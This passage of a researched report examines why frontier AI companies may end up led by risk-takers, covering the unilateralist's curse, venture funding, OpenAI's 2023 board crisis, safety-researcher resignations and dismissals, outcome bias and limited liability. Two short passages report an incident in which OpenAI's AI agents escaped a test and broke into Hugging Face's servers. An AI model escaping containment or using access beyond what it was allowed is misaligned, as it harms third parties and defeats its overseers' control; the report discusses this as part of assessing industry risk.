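where F(x) is the probability that the error is smaller than x. The probability that at least one group goes ahead is

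P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value of founding an AI company, V, is −1, and the errors in groups' estimates of V follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A group then founds a company only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With ten independent groups, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.84^10, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one founds a company is about 82%.

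| Groups able to act | Chance that someone acts if the project is harmful by one standard deviation | Chance if it is harmful by two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

The most hopeful of ten groups overestimates the value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so its members see a benefit of about half a standard deviation where there is really a harm of one. They could fear death more than anyone else in the field and still go ahead, because they sincerely believe the company will make everyone safer, including themselves. This selection fills the industry with optimists even if none of them has a taste for risk.

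A group that knows about the curse can correct for it by assuming that everyone else who could act has decided not to, and revising its estimate accordingly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting when projects' true values and groups' errors in estimating them both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each group should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when two groups could act, or above 1 when four could. A would-be founder who estimates the value at 0.8 should go ahead if nobody else could do it, but hold back if three other groups could.

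### How well the model fits AI founders

The model assumes that the groups' errors are independent. AI founders have read the same essays, argued with the same people and often worked in the same office, so they probably share many mistakes. If the errors of ten groups had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one goes ahead would fall from 82% to about 54%, which is still more than three times the chance for a single group.

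It also assumes that groups are as likely to underestimate the value of going ahead as to overestimate it, and that everyone acts for the common good. Both assumptions probably make the curse look milder than it is in this industry. Founders tend to overrate their own ventures. If each group's estimate were too high by half a standard deviation on average, a single group would go ahead 31% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so 98% of the time. A group hoping for wealth or power might also go ahead even when it thought the value to the world was slightly negative.

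Acting against the majority has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, lists Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, among those who were right to ignore prevailing opinion. Bostrom and colleagues accept that universal conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) adds that society usually copes with the curse. A researcher who is overoptimistic about a new drug does little damage, because years of testing follow, and an economy gains from founders who try ideas that will mostly fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. When an ordinary start-up fails, its founders and investors lose their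 money, so tolerating overoptimism in founders generally is a poor reason to tolerate it in the founders of AI companies.

The assumption that fits worst is that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. Every founder since 2015 has claimed that it matters who does. Founding a careful company could be good if it takes the lead from a careless one, even though the world would be safer with no AI companies.

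Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that a new competitor adds two percentage points in either case by speeding up the race. A careful founder lowers the total risk if the new company has more than a 20% chance of taking the lead. If the company's greater care reduces the risk by only four points instead of ten, it needs more than a 50% chance. The founder has to estimate how much safer the company would be than its rivals, how likely it is to overtake them, and how much it would speed them up. The curse applies to these estimates too, because the people who most overrate their own carefulness will be the most willing to found a company on that basis.

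So far the newcomers have mostly added to the competition. OpenAI did not displace Google, and Anthropic did not displace OpenAI. A founder can still do good if rivals copy the company's safety practices, as Amodei says they do, but that benefit has to outweigh the effect of adding another well-funded company to the race.

Bostrom and colleagues describe an earlier case in which fear of a rival overcame a scientist's caution. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make a bomb possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one and told his colleagues, which Bostrom and colleagues say set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him.

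## Do funding and departures leave bolder people in charge?

When Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project, it continued with one fewer person who might argue for stopping. The same may happen at AI companies when worried employees quit. Investors could have a similar effect if they fund the founders who take the biggest gambles. Either way, an industry could end up with unusually bold leaders even if its founders began with ordinary attitudes to risk.

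### Why investors like variable outcomes

A venture capital fund earns most of its profit from a few investments. Horsley Bridge, which invests in such funds, examined more than 7,000 of their investments from 1985 to 2014. About half lost money. The 6% that returned at least ten times their cost produced about 60% of the total returns.

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 50 companies. Each company can follow a cautious plan that is certain to return $2 million, or a bold plan that has a 10% chance of returning $30 million and otherwise returns nothing. The bold plan returns $3 million on average.

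If all 50 companies are cautious, the fund gets $100 million. If all are bold and their outcomes are independent, it gets $150 million on average. It gets less than $100 million about a quarter of the time, but the chance that every company fails is only 0.9^50, or 0.5%. Most investors would take the bold plans. A founder has one company, and a bold plan carries a 90% chance of ending up with nothing, so many founders would prefer the cautious plan.

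The fund therefore has a reason to look for founders who don't mind those odds. But it could also back cautious founders and press them to act boldly. The companies would then take large risks even though the fund hadn't chosen bold people to run them.

### When one failure destroys every holding

Spreading money over many companies protects a fund only if one company's failure leaves the others intact. Suppose each bold company also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. If one did, the other 49 holdings would be worthless too.

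| Companies in the fund | Chance that all of them fail commercially | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 63% |

Adding companies nearly eliminates the financial danger but greatly increases the shared danger. With 50 companies, the average return on the bold plans falls from $150 million to about $91 million, less than the cautious plans return, even if the investors put no value on their own lives. The bold plans return more money than the cautious plans only if each company's risk of causing a catastrophe is below about 0.8%.

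This calculation applies better to investors as a group than to any one of them. An investor who turns down a dangerous company makes the world safer only if nobody else funds it, and each investor can assume that somebody will.

Some people who work on AI safety conclude that founders in their field should be more cautious than investors like. An investor can't lose more than the sum invested, but an organisation that makes AI more dangerous could do harm without any such limit, so backing many daring projects is not a safe strategy. Others reply that a small safety organisation can do little damage when the rest of the industry is already spending so heavily on making AI more capable, and that too much caution would mainly prevent useful work. But they make an exception for anyone who starts another frontier AI company, so the two sides hardly disagree about the founders most relevant to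 this report.

### Do investors choose bold founders?

The portfolio argument implies that investors should want bold founders, but there is little evidence that they select for boldness. When Paul Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists about the qualities of founding teams, the investors mentioned ability and industry experience most often, followed by passion. Investors may not admit to favouring risk-takers, or may think of boldness as passion, but the survey provides no direct evidence that they seek it.

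The better-funded leaders whom Kerr and colleagues surveyed seemed more risk-tolerant, and investors may have chosen them for it. But bold founders may also be more likely to seek venture capital, since a cautious founder can grow a business slowly from its own sales.

Frontier AI companies are also unusual in how they are funded. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their profits, and OpenAI began with donations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on human extinction, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Bankman-Fried, who was willing to consider gambling the Earth at 51% odds, led the next one. Such different early backers make it hard to argue that investors picked Anthropic's founders for their taste for risk.

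Later funding may favour boldness more strongly, because only a company promising enormous growth can raise such large sums. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Shareholders in a listed company can also spread their money across many companies, so they share some of a venture fund's reasons for tolerating a gamble by any one of them.

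### Can a board replace a founder?

A board that could remove a reckless leader would work against any selection for boldness. OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman on 17 November 2023, when a non-profit controlled the company. Four of the six directors dismissed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. Within days they appointed an interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had publicly favoured much slower AI development.

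Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, quit in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it.

Altman returned after five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat and, six months later, left the company.

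OpenAI's directors had the legal power to replace a founder, but that power was of little use once nearly everyone who could build the technology was ready to follow him to Microsoft. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Many employees may have objected mainly to a sudden decision that nobody had explained to them, rather than to caution itself. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, published in March 2024, the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. A board with clear evidence of danger might have kept more of the staff on its side. Still, most of the directors who challenged Altman lost their positions, so any later board would have reason to hesitate before doing the same.

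### Departures over safety

Worried employees had been leaving OpenAI since Amodei's group left to found Anthropic, and several more left in the spring of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that forbade criticism, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI dropped the condition and he kept the shares.

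Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, and the company then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. Altman answered that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Sutskever made no such complaint in public and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

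Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his statement, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he called entering the final stage of the race a "hubristic gamble". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his shares to leave only weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing.

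Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't have to conflict, because more powerful models mostly seem better at doing what users intend. But two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, added that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards guaranteed occasional failures, which were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop a single mistake from becoming a disaster.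 In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports the company's reply that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. That week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests.

Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, and blamed the sprint from one launch to the next. Coxon also cited competition to explain Anthropic's behavior. These accounts from people who knew both companies well support the race explanation more than the idea that unusually bold people run the industry. However, people who resign on principle may be reluctant to call their friends reckless, and neither man was describing the chief executives specifically.

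### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident, made public in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

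OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers disagree, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says it accused her of opening an executive's email with access she had received for recruiting and had asked IT to remove. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

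OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If the three did mishandle information, their dismissal doesn't show whether the company gets rid of cautious people. It could still make cautious people quieter, because an employee who believes Korbak's account may avoid talking frankly to an outside auditor. The three wrote that colleagues were already afraid to speak up.

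### Are the people who stay less worried?

At Anthropic, the people who have stayed longest may be the most worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if worried people kept leaving. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. He gave no figures, and the pattern could have arisen because Anthropic's earliest employees joined a small company known mainly for its concern about safety, while later recruits had more ordinary reasons to join, such as pay. Still, his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that departures have removed most of the worried people from Anthropic's upper ranks.

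OpenAI may be different, since several of its best-known safety researchers moved to Anthropic. Such moves make one company more cautious and the other less so, without changing the average across the industry. This would fit Coxon's impression that the danger was better understood at Anthropic.

Nobody has published a count that compares the people who leave with those who stay. Resignation letters can't substitute for one, because researchers who quit over safety make the news more often than those who quit for a higher salary. If 10% of a company's worried employees and 15% of the others left each year, the worried share of the company would rise, even while newspapers kept reporting alarming resignations. To measure the actual trend, someone would have to ask employees about the danger when they join and then record who leaves.

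### Leave or stay?

On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He admits he dismissed warnings about AI for years because he loved his work and needed to believe it was harmless. He also has a stake in whether researchers leave, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and invited readers to help with that effort.

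Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. The main argument against leaving is that it makes the company less cautious. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Joe Benton, who left shortly before Coxon resigned, writes that many safety researchers he knows fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they will take part in enormous harm if they continue.

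Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers would oppose a dangerous launch. If ten objectors resign, the share of objectors falls to 22%. If the company replaces them with ten people who would all support the launch, it falls to 20%. But a public resignation can change minds. If the ten are not replaced and their departure persuades seven of the other 70 to become objectors, the share returns to 30%, and the company has ten fewer people to build the system.

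The case for staying also depends on whether objectors have influence. Twenty worried researchers who can delay a launch may do more good than thirty whom managers ignore. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, which shows that people can press for restraint without resigning. But Coxon told Time magazine, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. Employees who stay with that attitude add skill to the project without making it much more cautious.

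Some departures from OpenAI strengthened its competitors, since Amodei and Sutskever started new AI companies and Leike joined one. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon left the industry altogether. Benton went to METR because he thinks the public won't support limits on AI while it can't see what the companies are doing. But outside auditors still depend on insiders who are willing to explain what happened, as Korbak did for METR until OpenAI dismissed him.

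## Do lucky risk-takers rise to the top?

A company can end up with risk-takers in charge, even if nobody wants them there, just by promoting people for results that depend partly on luck.

Imagine 1,000 managers at the same level. Of these, 900 are careful, and their yearly results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 are bold, and their results have a standard deviation of 2. Both groups score zero on average, so boldness brings the company no benefit. The table shows how many managers in each group would beat a given score.

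| Score above | Careful managers | Bold managers | Bold managers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 31 | 18% |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 99% |

The bold tenth of the pool supplies about 85% of the managers who score above 3. It also supplies about 85% of those who score below −3, but a company looking for stars is likely to overlook them. The bold managers who score above 3 have no special talent, so next year they will score zero on average. Even if boldness lowered bold managers' average score by half a point, they would still make up 77% of those above 3.

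The share of bold people among those promoted depends on the promotion rule. A company that promoted everyone who scored above 1 three years in a row would choose six or seven people, about as many as before, but only 45% of them would be bold. If it instead promoted the eight people with the best three-year averages, about 85% of them would again be bold, because one huge year can make up for two poor ones.

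Compared with the best figure available, the example exaggerates how much bold leaders' results vary. In Cain and McKeon's study of chief executives who are pilots, their companies' share prices were only about 8% more volatile than average. With that gap, the bold tenth of managers would make up just under a fifth of those with results above 3. That is still nearly double their share of all managers, but careful managers would hold most of the top jobs.

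### Judging a decision by its result

A company could correct for luck by asking what risks its stars had taken. But people find it hard to make this correction even when they know the odds. They tend to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made, which is called *outcome bias*.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. When the researchers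 asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could notice that only the outcome differed. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so many people may judge by results as a matter of principle. But the 44 who thought it shouldn't count also rated the decision higher after a success.

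Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments was closer to the managers' situation. Forty students used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate people who had chosen between a certain $100 and a 50% chance of $200, which are worth the same on average.

| Choice | Rating if the gamble won, or would have won | Rating if it lost, or would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble | 3.0 | −8.9 |
| Took the $100 | 12.4 | 18.1 |

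Winning raised the gambler's rating by 12 points. Cautious people lost almost 6 points when they learned that the gamble would have paid off, so the students gave them some blame for missing a success. But the students still rated the cautious choice above the winning gamble. So outcome bias alone doesn't put gamblers at the top when the judges know the odds. A board comparing two profit figures usually doesn't know the odds behind them, and may have only the figures to judge by.

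Success stories can mislead people in a similar way. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* reports an experiment in which participants saw examples of successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated. They then bet on a new company and earned real rewards for betting well. Those shown dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely than those shown graduates to bet on a company founded by a dropout, even though they recognised that the examples were biased.

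### When a spectacular success suggests poor judgement

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting a rare event can be a sign of bad forecasting. It tests this with two laboratory experiments and with interest rate and inflation forecasts that professional analysts gave the Wall Street Journal. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly called six extreme events, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

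Rare events seldom give clear warning, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Suppose an extreme event happens in 5 of every 100 quarters. A careful forecaster predicts one twice and is right once, while a rash forecaster predicts one 30 times and is right twice. The rash forecaster has twice as many famous successes, but also 28 false alarms that people forget. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's warning that companies may promote managers who made a series of overconfident predictions on instinct.

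But venture capitalists can get rich from a few right guesses among many wrong ones, so accuracy isn't always the aim. The economic forecasters had no comparable reward for a few right guesses. Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release is more like the forecasters' task, because one bad error could outweigh many good calls.

In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that the very best performers can be less skilled, on average, than those just below them. In their model, people of varying skill play a game over many rounds, and in some games one success makes the next more likely. A nearly perfect score is very hard to get by skill alone, so it mainly indicates early luck that led to further successes.

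Differences in luck between fields can have the same effect. Suppose a manager's result is skill plus luck, and 900 managers work in a steady field and 100 in a volatile one. Skill has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in both fields. Luck varies as much as skill in the steady field and three times as much in the volatile field.

| Result | Chance that the manager works in the volatile field | Average skill of managers with this result |
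|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 55% | 1.12 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.74 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.64 |

Managers with a result of 3 are almost twice as skilled, on average, as those with a result of 6. A company that could hire anyone on the list should pass over the most successful people unless it can adjust for their field.

Repeated selection doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found in *When More Selection is Worse* that the average skill of those who survive a series of cuts can rise at first and later fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

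Denrell considers start-ups a volatile field, unlike sprinting, where nobody reaches an Olympic final without great ability, or retail, where he thinks a company has to be very good to succeed. On this view, a billion-dollar fortune is weaker evidence of skill for a technology founder than for a grocer.

### Contests for the top job

Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor (2008) modelled how promotion contests could favour overconfident executives. In their model, several managers compete to become chief executive. The board wants the most able one but can't observe ability directly, so it promotes the manager whose project has the best result. Each manager chooses how risky a project to run. Most dislike risk and choose safer projects, but an overconfident manager underestimates the danger and chooses a riskier one. Riskier projects make both very good and very bad results more likely, so the best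 result in a large group tends to come from someone who took a big risk.

The winner in this model resembles Ben, the hypothetical AI leader who goes ahead because he underestimates the risk. A winner like this doesn't have to enjoy danger. The board acts in the shareholders' interest and uses the information it has. Some overconfidence may even benefit shareholders, because an ordinary chief executive is more cautious than they would like. Too much overconfidence leads to bad investments, and in the model the board dismisses chief executives who are extremely overconfident or extremely timid.

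Gambling helps most when many people want the same job. If one bold manager from the earlier example competes against one careful manager, each wins half the time, because the bold one is as likely to do very badly as very well. Against nine careful managers, the bold one wins about 24% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten had equal chances.

*Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?* (Santos-Pinto, 2022) uses a different model, in which a worker overestimates how much their effort achieves and a rival who isn't overconfident knows this. Under certain conditions, a little overconfidence improves the worker's chance of promotion, but a lot reduces it.

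Data on real promotions partly support the idea. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) reports that when American companies promote from within, they tend to pick a more confident candidate. The sample covered 10,595 top executives from 1994 to 2016, according to UNSW Business School's *Succession planning checklist*. The tendency was stronger where directors were hard to remove or sat on many boards, and the researchers suggest that such directors may mistake luck for skill. But the study measured overconfidence by how executives handled their stock options. An executive who keeps a large, risky holding in one company may be overconfident or simply tolerant of risk, so the result doesn't show which trait boards favour.

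Some boards may also have good reasons to want a bolder leader. *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the research, found that mature, low-risk companies tended to appoint overconfident executives and became more valuable and better at innovating. *Who shall succeed?* reports that boards usually replace a retiring chief executive with someone of similar confidence, but tend to choose someone neither overconfident nor timid after firing one. So boards don't always prefer the boldest candidate, and a visible failure can make them more careful.

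### A clean record can hide a large risk

The bold managers discussed so far have bad years about as often as good ones, which gives a board some warning. A small chance of ruin gives much less warning. A leader who cuts safety margins might run a 5% risk of ruin every year and save money in the years when nothing goes wrong. The chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Most such leaders would therefore last ten years with no disasters and higher profits than their careful rivals, and they would look prudent.

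Ten years without a disaster should reassure us only slightly. If half of all leaders run a 5% yearly risk and the other half run a 0.1% risk, ten such years lower the chance that a randomly chosen leader is one of the reckless ones only from 50% to 38%. It would take 59 years without a disaster to reject a 5% yearly risk at the usual 95% confidence level, and about 300 to reject a 1% risk. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and its systems have changed so much since then that its early years are weak evidence of how dangerous the current ones are.

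A clean record is even weaker evidence that the risk was low when the possible failure is human extinction. Nobody would be left to record the failure, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, however large the risk was.

Near misses, where chance prevents a disaster, could supply the missing evidence, but people often treat them as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed.

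In further studies, people who knew about near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. An AI leader could get used to a high estimated risk of catastrophe in the same way.

How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, by the security expert Schneier (2015), quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in which people underestimated the danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not occurred, but seeing it as a disaster that had almost happened counteracted this effect. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that Peter Madsen examined two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that people reported fewer near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety. A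 company may therefore report few near misses because it is safe or because it has stopped looking for them.

A confident executive might note that OpenAI survived and investigated its agents' escape into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, while a worried one might ask what more capable agents would have done. OpenAI had METR audit the incident, which suggests that it did not treat the episode simply as a success.

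Good luck can also make people take more risks. In research described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, participants who had done well at predicting random events made riskier bets afterwards. The luckier they had been, the more they tended to credit their own skill. People who understood probability better were more pessimistic overall but just as strongly affected. A founder with an ordinary taste for risk could similarly become bolder after one big success.

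### How many successes separate skill from luck?

Baron and Hershey accept that results are fair evidence when the judge can't see what the decision-maker knew. Outsiders judging a founder are usually in this position. Someone who kept choosing winners may have had good information or an ability that no one else could observe, so it is a mistake to dismiss every success as luck.

Founders' later ventures provide some support. Paul Gompers and colleagues found that American founders who had taken one venture-backed company public had about a 30% chance of doing so again, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders. Skill could explain the difference, but successful founders also find it easier to raise money and hire good people.

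To see how many successes it takes, suppose 10,000 founders each attempt a series of independent long shots. The 1,000 skilled founders succeed 30% of the time, and the other 9,000 succeed 10% of the time.

| Successes in a row | Unskilled founders with this record | Skilled founders with this record | Chance that such a founder is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 300 | 25% |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
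| 3 | 9 | 27 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 90% |

A single success is three times as likely to belong to an unskilled founder as to a skilled one, because there are so many more unskilled founders, but four successes in a row are strong evidence of skill. This fits Denrell's view that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to reflect luck than skill, at least if skilled people are rare.

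The answer depends on how much difference skill makes. If skilled founders succeeded 15% of the time instead of 30%, it would take 11 successes in a row to be 90% sure that a founder was skilled. Failures are also evidence. In the original example, a founder with three successes and five failures has only a 46% chance of being skilled, so a biography that leaves out the failures is seriously misleading.

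Few people make 11 long-shot bets, and real bets are rarely independent. Denrell writes that "luck breeds more luck", because a company that has a great year starts the next with an advantage. If fame raised unskilled founders' chance of success from 10% to 20% and skilled founders' from 30% to 40%, the next success would double the odds that a founder is skilled instead of tripling them.

Luck is hard to rule out even for companies, which have much longer track records than founders. In Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, one of the researchers describes their study of more than 25,000 companies over 45 years. Fewer than 350 had results that stood out from chance, and a company needed at least ten years in the top 10% to qualify.

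### The records of AI leaders

Elon Musk is the founder best known for taking long shots. By August 2008, SpaceX's first three rocket launches had failed and Tesla was running out of cash. Musk put most of his remaining fortune into the two companies. SpaceX's fourth launch reached orbit in September, and Tesla completed a rescue funding round on Christmas Eve. If both companies had failed, textbooks would probably use the same decisions as examples of recklessness.

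Musk's career is also the best evidence for skill. Compaq bought his first company, Zip2, in 1999, and eBay bought PayPal in 2002. With SpaceX and Tesla, that makes four successes, which would give a 90% chance of skill in the example above. But the successes were not independent, since the money from PayPal paid for the later bets. PayPal's board had also replaced Musk as chief executive two years before the sale. Even so, his record is hard to explain by luck alone. He is probably both good at building companies and willing to risk losing them.

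Mark Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook in 2006, and in 2012 he paid about $1 billion for Instagram, which had 13 employees. Both now look like excellent decisions. His bet on virtual reality has lost more than $60 billion since 2020, but Meta's advertising profits were large enough to absorb the losses. His willingness to risk overspending on AI follows a career in which big bets either paid off or did his company no lasting harm.

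The other leaders fit the pattern less well. Sam Altman's first start-up, Loopt, sold for about $43 million in 2012, a modest result, yet Y Combinator put him in charge two years later. Dario Amodei had led AI research but had never run a company before Anthropic. Demis Hassabis closed his video-game studio in 2005 before founding DeepMind, which was a long shot. He later shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers could check its predictions against shapes measured in laboratories, so this success owes more to skill than to luck.

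All five leaders founded or co-founded their AI companies or, in Zuckerberg's case, the parent company, so none of them won the kind of internal contest that Goel and Thakor describe. Past success could still have helped some of them attract money and staff, especially Musk when he started xAI. But promotion based on results explains who becomes a salaried executive better than who leads a frontier AI company.

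Even founders who are skilled at business may not be skilled at avoiding catastrophe, because business failures are often recoverable. Musk, for example, could learn from three lost rockets and try again.

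## How do large rewards and a capped personal loss change the decision?

Even a founder with an ordinary tolerance for risk might gamble if winning paid enough and other people bore most of the losses. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mainly in companies with debt.

### When a worse project pays the owners more

Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million. The shareholders own whatever is left after the debt. If the company is worth less than it owes, they can walk away, because *limited liability* means that they can lose only what they invested. With a company worth V and a debt of B, the shareholders receive

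max(0, V − B).

The company has to choose between two projects. The safe one leaves it worth $120 million for certain. The risky one is equally likely to leave it worth $200 million or $20 million.

| | Whole company | Shareholders | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | $120 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Risky project succeeds | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Risky project fails | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
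| Risky project on average | $110 million | $50 million | $60 million |

The risky project is worth $10 million less on average, but it pays the shareholders $30 million more because the lenders lose $40 million. This is *risk-shifting*, which means choosing a more variable strategy because one keeps the gains while others bear much of the losses.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that lenders can anticipate this problem. A lender who expects the company to choose the risky project will lend only about $60 million in return for a promise to repay $100 million, or will insist on a contract that forbids the project. The owners therefore bear the cost when they borrow, which gives them a reason to commit in advance to avoiding the risky project.

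Shareholders' incentive to shift risk also depends on the size of the debt, and it is strongest when the company is close to failure. If the company owed only $10 million, the safe project would pay shareholders $110 million and the risky one would pay $100 million on average, so they would choose the safe one.

The people an AI company endangers are in a worse position than its lenders, because they never agreed to the risk and can't charge for it. Häggström doubts that individual consent could solve this, since giving every person a veto would block almost any project that affects many people. He argues that the companies need democratic approval instead and don't have it.

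### Harm too large to pay for

Courts can do some of what a lender's contract does by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this fails when the harm is larger than the company's assets. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm, and could remove the risk for $50 million. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth 20 times its cost. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and skipping the precaution saves it $40 million on average. Shavell added that such a company has little reason to buy liability insurance, which would mostly cover harm it would never have had to pay for.

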